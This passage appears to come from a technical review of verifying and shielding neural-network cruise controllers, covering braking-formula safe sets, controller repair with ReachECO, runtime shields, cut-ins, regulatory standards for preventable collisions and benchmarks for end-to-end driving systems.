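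For example, suppose the closing speed is 10 m/s, full braking gives 8 m/s² of deceleration, and the controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The set then begins at a gap of 6.25 metres. Holding speed until the next decision closes the gap by 1 metre, so it is allowed only above 7.25 metres. A network that holds speed at 7 metres fails the check immediately, because the gap would shrink to 6 metres and the car could no longer avoid a crash. Forward reachability would reveal the same failure only if the analysis continued until the cars touched.

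The set of starting states has a curved boundary, but the efficient programs for checking networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curve between straight segments, then use an existing program to search for states in which the network chooses a forbidden action. The enclosure ensures that the search misses no such state. Each state the program reports lies in a region where the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, so another program can test the original curved condition there exactly and discard false alarms.

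The same study also examined networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and one of them could be proved safe in level flight only because this last, exact test removed the false alarms. For the cruise control networks, the whole procedure took between 47 and 300 seconds and produced either a proof of safety or a complete list of the regions where the network failed. The largest network in the study had 270 ReLU neurons.

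Tools for checking networks without a car in the loop also have a competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a new version of its standard problem format can express nonlinear conditions, which the curved boundary requires. The organisers also changed how they judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated condition by a small tolerance, so one program could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. A submitted state must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs. Rounding can still decide cases extremely close to a boundary, and a proof that covers a whole safe set always has to deal with such cases.

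This approach gives a far stronger guarantee than the cruise control benchmark because it covers unlimited time and includes the hardest survivable starts. However, it requires first finding the invariant set and proving it correct. The braking formula gives this set for two cars in one lane, but for many other systems nobody knows such a set. The guarantee also holds only under its assumptions. If the leader may brake, the set and the permitted actions are different, so the highway study had to derive new ones.

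### Repairing a controller that fails

A failed proof leaves the designer with a list of bad states and an unsafe controller. Changing the action just before the crash is often too late to prevent it, while retraining changes the controller everywhere and may create new failures. Kresse and colleagues' repair method, ReachECO, uses the failed proof to find where the controller should have acted differently. The "ECO" refers to engineering change orders, small corrections to a finished circuit.

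Their controllers learn by gradient descent like other neural networks, but are lookup tables that divide the range of gaps and speed differences into cells and assign one action to each cell. The verifier can therefore read off the exact action instead of estimating a range of possible actions, and a repair can change one cell without affecting any other.

The method keeps a record of losing states, its name for unavoidable-collision states, and proceeds as follows:

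1. It calculates forwards, box by box, until a box could crash or enter a recorded losing state within the next decision.
2. From that failing box, it searches for other actions that would avoid this.
3. If there are none, it goes back one decision and searches for actions that keep the car safe for one decision longer. It records as losing any box from which every available action leads to losing states.
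4. Once it finds a way out, it changes the actions in the cells concerned and resumes the forward calculation from the earliest decision affected.

The stopped-car example from the section on reachability shows why the method has to go back to earlier decisions. The follower decides once a second and can brake at 5 m/s². It starts 30 metres away at 15 m/s, and the trained controller holds its speed. After one second it is 15 metres away, and after two it hits the stopped car. The method first tries to repair the second decision. Full braking there avoids an immediate crash but leaves the follower 2.5 metres away at 10 m/s, where every action leads to a crash within the next second. Both that state and the one at 15 metres are therefore losing. The method then returns to the first decision, two seconds before the crash, where full braking leaves the follower 17.5 metres away at 10 m/s, with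 enough room to stop.

Several repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs, preferring small changes to the original controller. If no such combination exists, the method goes further back in time. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, either with a controller and a proof of its safety or with the answer "unknown".

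The proofs for the cruise control task also cover unlimited time, but they use a different method from the one-decision check. The forward calculation continues until all the boxes for the next decision lie inside the boxes for the present one, after which no new states can appear. Every run reached this point within 200 decisions, or 20 seconds of driving.

The starting boxes cover about 96% of the survivable states in which the gap is closing and no larger than a chosen maximum. The states they miss are mainly those right next to the boundary of the losing set, which are the most demanding starts. The boxes miss them because the boundary is curved and each box must lie entirely outside the losing set. Even so, a proof of safety from these boxes is a very different claim from a proof for a box that begins 79 metres behind a faster leader.

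The time needed depended on how much information the method had about the losing states in advance. For gaps of up to 30 metres, verification and repair together took the following times, averaged over five controllers.

| Information about losing states | Time |
|---|---|
| None, and the method recorded none | 163 s |
| None at first, but the method recorded those it found | 29 s |
| Part of the set, calculated beforehand | 11 s |
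| The exact set | 3 s |

The method never has to search more than one decision ahead if it has the exact set, because it can check directly whether an action leads to a state where a crash is unavoidable. Without the set, it has to identify those states by trying alternative actions. For gaps of up to 100 metres, this meant searching at least 11 decisions ahead, which was impractical with 11 alternatives to try each time. When Kresse and colleagues allowed only full braking as an alternative, the repair took 19 seconds even without the exact set. This restriction relies on knowing that full braking is always the best way to avoid a crash.

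Before repair, each of the five controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 simulated runs. Afterwards they never crashed, so all those crashes had been avoidable. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because they no longer incurred the crash penalty. With the exact losing set, the repair changed the action in about 8% of states, mostly close to the boundary. Retraining the same controllers on the failures the verifier found also led to a proof, but it changed the action in 97% of states.

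Kresse and colleagues retrained an ordinary network without the verifier for another 200,000 steps. They rewarded it for keeping its distance and began a tenth of the episodes just inside the survivable region. They repeated this five times and tested each network at ten stages, and every version still crashed from some starts near the boundary. Adding hard starts to training, as the highway study suggests, may improve a controller considerably without making it safe from all of them.

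A repair can also change behaviour that was never dangerous. In another task, a simulated car had to steer round obstacles, and the original controller completed 1,000 random runs without a collision. The verifier still found a possible collision after three decisions. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. Some of those cells cover states that the random runs almost never visited. The controller may have had a rare fault there, or the boxes may have included states that the car could not reach. Kresse and colleagues do not rule out either explanation.

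The cruise control times do not apply to a real car. With the benchmark's unrealistic 100 m/s² of braking, a single decision can remove 10 m/s of closing speed. If the follower is closing at 20 m/s, full braking removes that speed in two decisions and two metres. With brakes of 8 m/s², it takes 25 decisions and 25 metres. A controller that brakes too late would then make its mistake many more decisions before the crash, so the search would have to go back further unless the designer supplied the losing set from the braking formula. A leader that can brake would make the search harder still, because it adds a variable and widens the boxes at every step.

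## Staying in the safe set on the road, and being forced out of it

A designer can check a network's actions one at a time while the car is moving, instead of proving the network safe before the drive. A shield replaces any action that would take the car out of the guaranteed-safe set. The runtime checks in the highway study were shields. When the leader braked, they prevented every crash with a network that crashed almost every time without them.

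### The argument behind a shield

From every state in the guaranteed-safe set, at least one action keeps the car in the set until the next decision, whatever the leader does within its limits. If the car starts in the set and the shield permits only such actions, the car never leaves, because each permitted action leaves it in a state with another such action, as in Teuber and colleagues' one-decision check. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proves this by induction for learned controllers in general, provided the system starts in a provably safe state.

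Suppose a follower is travelling at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s. Both cars can brake at 8 m/s², and the controller makes ten decisions a second. The shield must allow for the leader braking fully at any time. At a gap of 34.25 metres or more, the follower may hold its speed until the next decision. At 33 metres it must brake at 3.3 m/s² or harder, and at 32 metres at 6 m/s² or harder. At 31.25 metres it must brake fully.

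At 31 metres no action passes the check, so the induction has no base case. Full braking is still the shield's best option, but the cars will collide if the leader also brakes fully.

If the leader holds its speed, full braking soon brings the follower back into the safe set. While the follower brakes fully, the point where it would stop stays fixed, and the point where the leader could stop moves forward at the leader's speed. A follower 10 metres short of the required gap behind a leader at 20 m/s is therefore back in the set after half a second.

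Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to deal with forbidden actions. Action replacement substitutes a safe action, such as full braking. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the network chose. Action masking lets the network choose only from safe actions. They compared the three on balancing a pendulum upright and on controlling a simulated drone. All three kept the systems safe, and replacement, the simplest, gave the best average performance. Training also went better when the network lost some reward each time the shield intervened.

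### The robust action governor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents an early projection-based shield for a learned cruise controller. Every half second, the shield solves a small optimization problem to find the acceleration closest to the network's choice that keeps the car in the safe set for every permitted action of the leader. The follower can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², a limit chosen for comfort, and the leader at up to 1.5 m/s², a limit taken from a standard city driving cycle.

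The governor enforces a time gap of one to two seconds, so falling too far behind also breaks the rule. Li and colleagues find the safe set with the backward calculation described earlier, starting from all the states that break the rule and allowing for every permitted leader action. They call the result of each round an unrecoverable set and treat every state outside the tenth set as safe.

Ten half-second rounds show only that the follower can obey the rule for the next five seconds. The inductive argument holds only for the set that the rounds would eventually converge to. If the tenth set is still growing, the governor could reach a state where its optimization problem has no solution.

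The experiment compared training with and without the governor, 20 times each. Training began with a controller that aimed for a time gap of 2.5 seconds, which is outside the permitted range, and rewarded it for approaching 1.5 seconds. Without the governor, the time gap was often outside the permitted range at first, and occasionally still was after training. With the governor, which also required every training run to start in the safe set, the time gap stayed within the range throughout training and later tests, and the controller learned faster. A time gap outside the range is not necessarily a crash, so these results don't show how many crashes the governor prevented.

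The governor has to stay on after training. When it corrects an action, the learning program records the resulting reward as if the network's own action had earned it. The network can therefore explore freely, but it gets no signal to stop proposing unsafe actions.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the leader braking at no more than 1.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the rule permits gaps of 20 to 40 metres. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, while a follower limited to 3 m/s² needs 66.7 metres. The follower would need a gap of 41.7 metres to avoid a crash, so it would hit the leader from any gap the rule permits.

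### Limits from the braking formula

De Cooman and Suykens apply the braking formula directly instead of calculating sets backwards. Their highway controller selects a change in speed, and a separate program carries it out. In each state, the formula gives the smallest and largest change that would still let the car stop behind its leader. In two of their four designs, the network's output for speed is a number between −1 and 1, which the program rescales to fit between these limits. The network therefore cannot select a forbidden change, which makes this masking in Krasowski and colleagues' terms.

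The controller can also choose ready-made manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or speeding up by 2 m/s. A manoeuvre can begin only if the car would meet the braking criterion during the manoeuvre and at the end. To predict this, the program moves the car to its new lane and speed and leaves everything else unchanged, so it ignores how the gap changes during the manoeuvre. For example, if the car is 5 m/s faster than its new leader, the gap shrinks by 25 metres during a five-second lane change. The program therefore repeats the check at every time step and aborts the manoeuvre if the check fails.

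Unlike the governor, this design has a fallback for states outside the safe set. An emergency option, available in every state, slows the car as quickly as possible and moves its speed towards the nearest permitted value. This gives the car a sensible action to take, but it cannot restore the guarantee.

De Cooman and Suykens trained ten controllers for each of the four designs, and none crashed in training or evaluation. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the other cars followed fixed rules meant to imitate ordinary driving. The first network in the highway study also avoided crashes in similar traffic, even without a shield, but it crashed when the car ahead braked hard.

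### What a shield costs

The most obvious drawback of the shield is that it makes the follower brake early. A follower at 30 m/s could approach a leader holding a steady 20 m/s to within 6.25 metres before it had to brake. The shield makes it start braking at about 34 metres in case the leader makes an emergency stop, which rarely happens. A driver who wants to close up before overtaking would have to slow down or pull out earlier. A shield can also block safe actions that it cannot verify.

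The governor took about 30 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a controller that acts twice a second. Each training episode (a batch of many short drives) took about 130 seconds with the governor, longer than without it.

The shield's most serious drawback is its dependence on a model, which has to cover everything the real cars can do, including the effects of sensor errors and worn brakes. If the model assumes braking at 8 m/s² and the car achieves only 6, the shield will permit actions that lead to a crash, and more training will not correct this. Krasowski and colleagues state that their methods cannot be applied where no such model exists.

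### When another car cuts in

All these designs let the designer choose where the car starts. On the road, another driver can create a new starting state at any moment. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a leader at the same speed. With equal brakes and no delay, it is well inside the guaranteed-safe set. A car travelling at 20 m/s then moves into the gap from the next lane. The follower is still travelling at 30 m/s, but its gap is now shorter, and it needs a longer one because its new leader is slower.

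| Gap when the other car enters | Position of the follower |
|---|---|
| 35 m | Still in the guaranteed-safe set |
| 15 m | Outside the set, but can avoid a crash if the other car brakes at no more than about 4.6 m/s² |
| 5 m | Crash unavoidable, even if the other car holds its speed |

With a gap of 15 metres, the follower is 16.25 metres short of the distance it needs. If it brakes fully and the other car holds its speed, it returns to the safe set after 0.81 seconds. Until then, whether it can avoid a crash depends on what the other driver does.

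No following distance protects against a cut-in, because the other car can enter directly in front of the follower's bumper. A shield that had to guarantee safety against every possible cut-in would never let the follower drive faster than the traffic beside it. The follower would have to crawl past a queue in the exit lane even if the rest of the motorway were empty. In practice, designers weaken the requirement. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version called legal safety, under which an inevitable collision caused by someone else doesn't count as a failure of the controller.

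### Choosing where a vehicle may merge

The operator of a rail network has more control over cut-ins because it knows where each vehicle will join. Barkai and colleagues allow a pod to merge at a position if the gap is at least a fixed safety distance plus the braking term (v² − u²)/2b, where v is the speed of the line of pods and u is the speed of the merging pod. If the merging pod is faster, the safety distance alone is enough.

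Their controller for the first pod behind the newcomer then rebuilds the normal gap. It works with the spacing error

gap − r − hv − (v² − u²)/2b

where r is the distance between pods at rest and h is the normal time gap. A negative error means that the pod is too close. Unless the pod has reached its braking or acceleration limit, the controller makes the error shrink towards zero exponentially. As the speeds become equal, the pod settles at its usual distance of r + hv.

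Barkai and colleagues prove that the pair of pods never leaves the safe set if the rate of this correction is at least bh/(r − d), where b is the braking, h the time gap, r the distance at rest and d the safety distance. Their simulation uses b = 4 m/s², h = 0.7 s, r = 1 m and d = 0.5 m, so the guarantee requires a rate of at least 5.6 per second. A weaker correction might respond too slowly at the boundary.

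A second condition protects the pods further back. If each keeps exactly its normal spacing and the first follower never rolls backwards, then no pod in the line comes too close to the next. The proof that the first follower never rolls backwards requires the spacing error to be zero or more at the start, which means a longer gap. For a line travelling at 7 m/s, the two conditions give these distances:

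| Speed of merging pod | First follower can stay safe from | Proof covers the whole line from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 6.6 m | 12.0 m |
| 3.5 m/s | 5.1 m | 10.5 m |
| 7 m/s | 0.5 m | 5.9 m |

In the simulation, a pod joined 5.1 metres ahead at 3.5 m/s and immediately braked to a standstill, which put the first follower exactly on the boundary of the safe set. The gap fell below the safety distance when the first follower used a standard controller. The new controller kept the whole line safe, and the pods returned to their normal spacing once the newcomer sped up again.

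The simulation went beyond the proof because its starting state did not meet the condition for the whole line and messages between pods arrived up to 0.2 seconds late. It also prevented the pods from rolling backwards, whereas the proof has to show that they don't. Cars would be harder to cover because their brakes differ and take time to act. A rail operator can also hold a pod back until its position is admissible, but a following car on a motorway cannot control the car in the next lane.

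### Which collisions a regulator expects a car to prevent

Regulators therefore have to decide which cut-ins an automated car must handle without crashing. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering within its lane. Under its 2021 text, these systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) explains that the 2021 text bases the threshold for preventable collisions on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver. A 2022 amendment included two models of such a driver.

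Under the human standard, some crashes count as unavoidable even though an automated car could physically avoid them. When a car at 20 m/s cuts in ahead of one at 30 m/s and holds its speed, a driver in the rear car who reacts after 0.92 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 17.5 metres to avoid a crash. An automated car that brakes instantly at 8 m/s² needs only 6.25 metres. At gaps between these two distances, a regulation based on the driver would excuse the automated car for a crash it could have avoided.

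De Gelder and Op den Camp quantify both "foreseeable" and "preventable" using 63 hours of recorded driving by 20 people, which included 297 cut-ins. They count a cut-in as foreseeable if its gap and speeds lie within a range chosen so that cut-ins outside it occur less often than a set threshold. When they lowered the threshold from once in 10 hours to once in 100 hours, the shortest foreseeable gap fell from 3.1 metres to 0.9, and the lowest foreseeable speed of the vehicle cutting in fell from 70% of the follower's speed to 10%. At motorway speeds, no braking could prevent a crash in the worst of these cut-ins, so a test that covered every foreseeable cut-in would include some unavoidable crashes.

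The word "preventable" excludes crashes that a driver could not be expected to avoid. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated each cut-in repeatedly with a model driver whose reaction time varies around 0.92 seconds, and called a collision preventable if the driver avoided it more than half the time. At 10 m/s, collisions were preventable in every cut-in at more than 20 metres, but at 50 m/s they were not preventable across a large range of gaps and speeds.

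De Gelder and Op den Camp's model driver is probably too weak a standard. It crashed in about 0.2% of simulated cut-ins. At the recorded rate of 4.7 cut-ins an hour, that would mean a crash about every 100 hours, or three or four a year for someone who drives an hour a day. Real drivers do far better, perhaps because they see many cut-ins coming. The recordings contain few extreme cut-ins, so the simulated ones depend partly on the statistical method used to fill the gaps. De Gelder and Op den Camp present the study as a proof of concept and say the driver model needs more evidence.

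A regulator must also choose between testing average performance and testing each cut-in. If an automated car only has to crash less often than the model driver over all cut-ins, it may crash in some that the driver would avoid crashing in, as long as it does better in others. Testing each cut-in separately rules this out but makes approval slower. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that the delay could reduce safety if the car was already an improvement on average.

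### A benchmark with some impossible starts

Unavoidable collisions also appear in tests of newer systems that drive directly from camera images. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six of these systems, built on models that interpret images and text or on models that generate video. They drew a pedestrian or a stationary car into the test vehicle's path in 4,273 real scenes and compared the paths each system planned with and without the object. If the vehicle kept driving as recorded, it would hit the object after 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds.

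The braking formula shows which of these starts make a crash unavoidable. A vehicle travelling at speed v that will reach a stationary object in t seconds is vt metres away. With maximum braking b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if v is no more than 2bt. If b is 8 m/s² and the object is half a second away, the limit is 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. At one second away, the limit is 58 km/h, which is above the benchmark's top speed of 40 km/h.

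Theodoridis and colleagues found the same pattern by simulating the braking. Collisions were unavoidable only when the warning was half a second, and then in 22% of the samples from one source of scenes and 28% from the other. Excluding these samples changed the improvement in safe plans by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The change was so small because the systems also failed when braking could have worked. With half a second's warning, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by less than one percentage point for every system. Even in the best result, with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, 62% of plans were unsafe. Each test covers a single four-second plan, so it doesn't show whether a system would have braked harder in its next plan.

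For one system, the problem was mainly too little relevant training. After brief training on edited scenes, its improvement in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. Theodoridis and colleagues kept the unavoidable collisions in this training, with full braking as the target, so that the system would learn to slow down as much as possible. This is a simpler way to train for softer impacts than a graded penalty, because the system copies the right response instead of discovering it.

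### Judging a controller that drove itself into the state

Calling a crash unavoidable can excuse a controller that could have prevented it by braking earlier. Suppose a follower at 30 m/s approaches a stationary queue in clear view, starts braking fully at 40 metres and hits the last car at 16 m/s. The crash was unavoidable by the time it braked, but it could have stopped if it had braked fully at 56.25 metres, half a second earlier. If the controller is assessed only from 40 metres onwards, its failure to brake in time is missed.

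Investigators can work backwards from a recorded crash to find the last moment when it was avoidable. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for any traffic situation. At each moment, a program keeps the other vehicles on their recorded paths and searches for a combination of braking and steering that would have avoided them all. If there is none, the crash was already unavoidable. Yan and colleagues use the method to test warning systems, which should give the alarm before the crash becomes unavoidable, but it can also show when a controller could no longer prevent the crash.

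The method uses what the other vehicles did next, information the controller did not have. Three crashes show why this matters. In each, the follower initially drives at a steady 30 m/s, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s².

| What happened | Last moment when full braking would have worked | Who took the follower out of the guaranteed-safe set? |
|---|---|---|
| The follower started braking 40 m from a stationary queue | 0.54 s before it braked | The follower |
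| The follower closed to 20 m behind a leader at 20 m/s, which then braked fully | 0.38 s before the leader braked | The follower, 1.1 s before the leader braked |
| A car at 20 m/s cut in 5 m ahead and held its speed | 0.13 s before the cut-in | The other driver |

To avoid the second and third crashes, the follower would have had to brake before the other driver did anything unusual, so the last moment when the crash was avoidable can't determine blame alone. In the second crash, the follower had already chosen to depend on the leader not braking hard, whereas in the third it was in the guaranteed-safe set until the other car entered the lane. Legal safety should excuse the follower only in the third crash.

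Even then, the follower may have missed a warning. If the other car had been indicating for two seconds, it would have been 25 metres ahead when the signal began. Braking at just over 2 m/s² from then on would have prevented the crash. Whether a controller should respond to an indicator this way is a question about good driving that we can't answer with a braking formula.

This leads to a stricter way of counting crashes in tests. At the start of each run and again at each cut-in, the evaluator checks whether full braking could avoid a crash, the same check used to filter training scenarios. If the crash was avoidable at every check, it counts against the controller, even if nothing could have prevented it in the final second.
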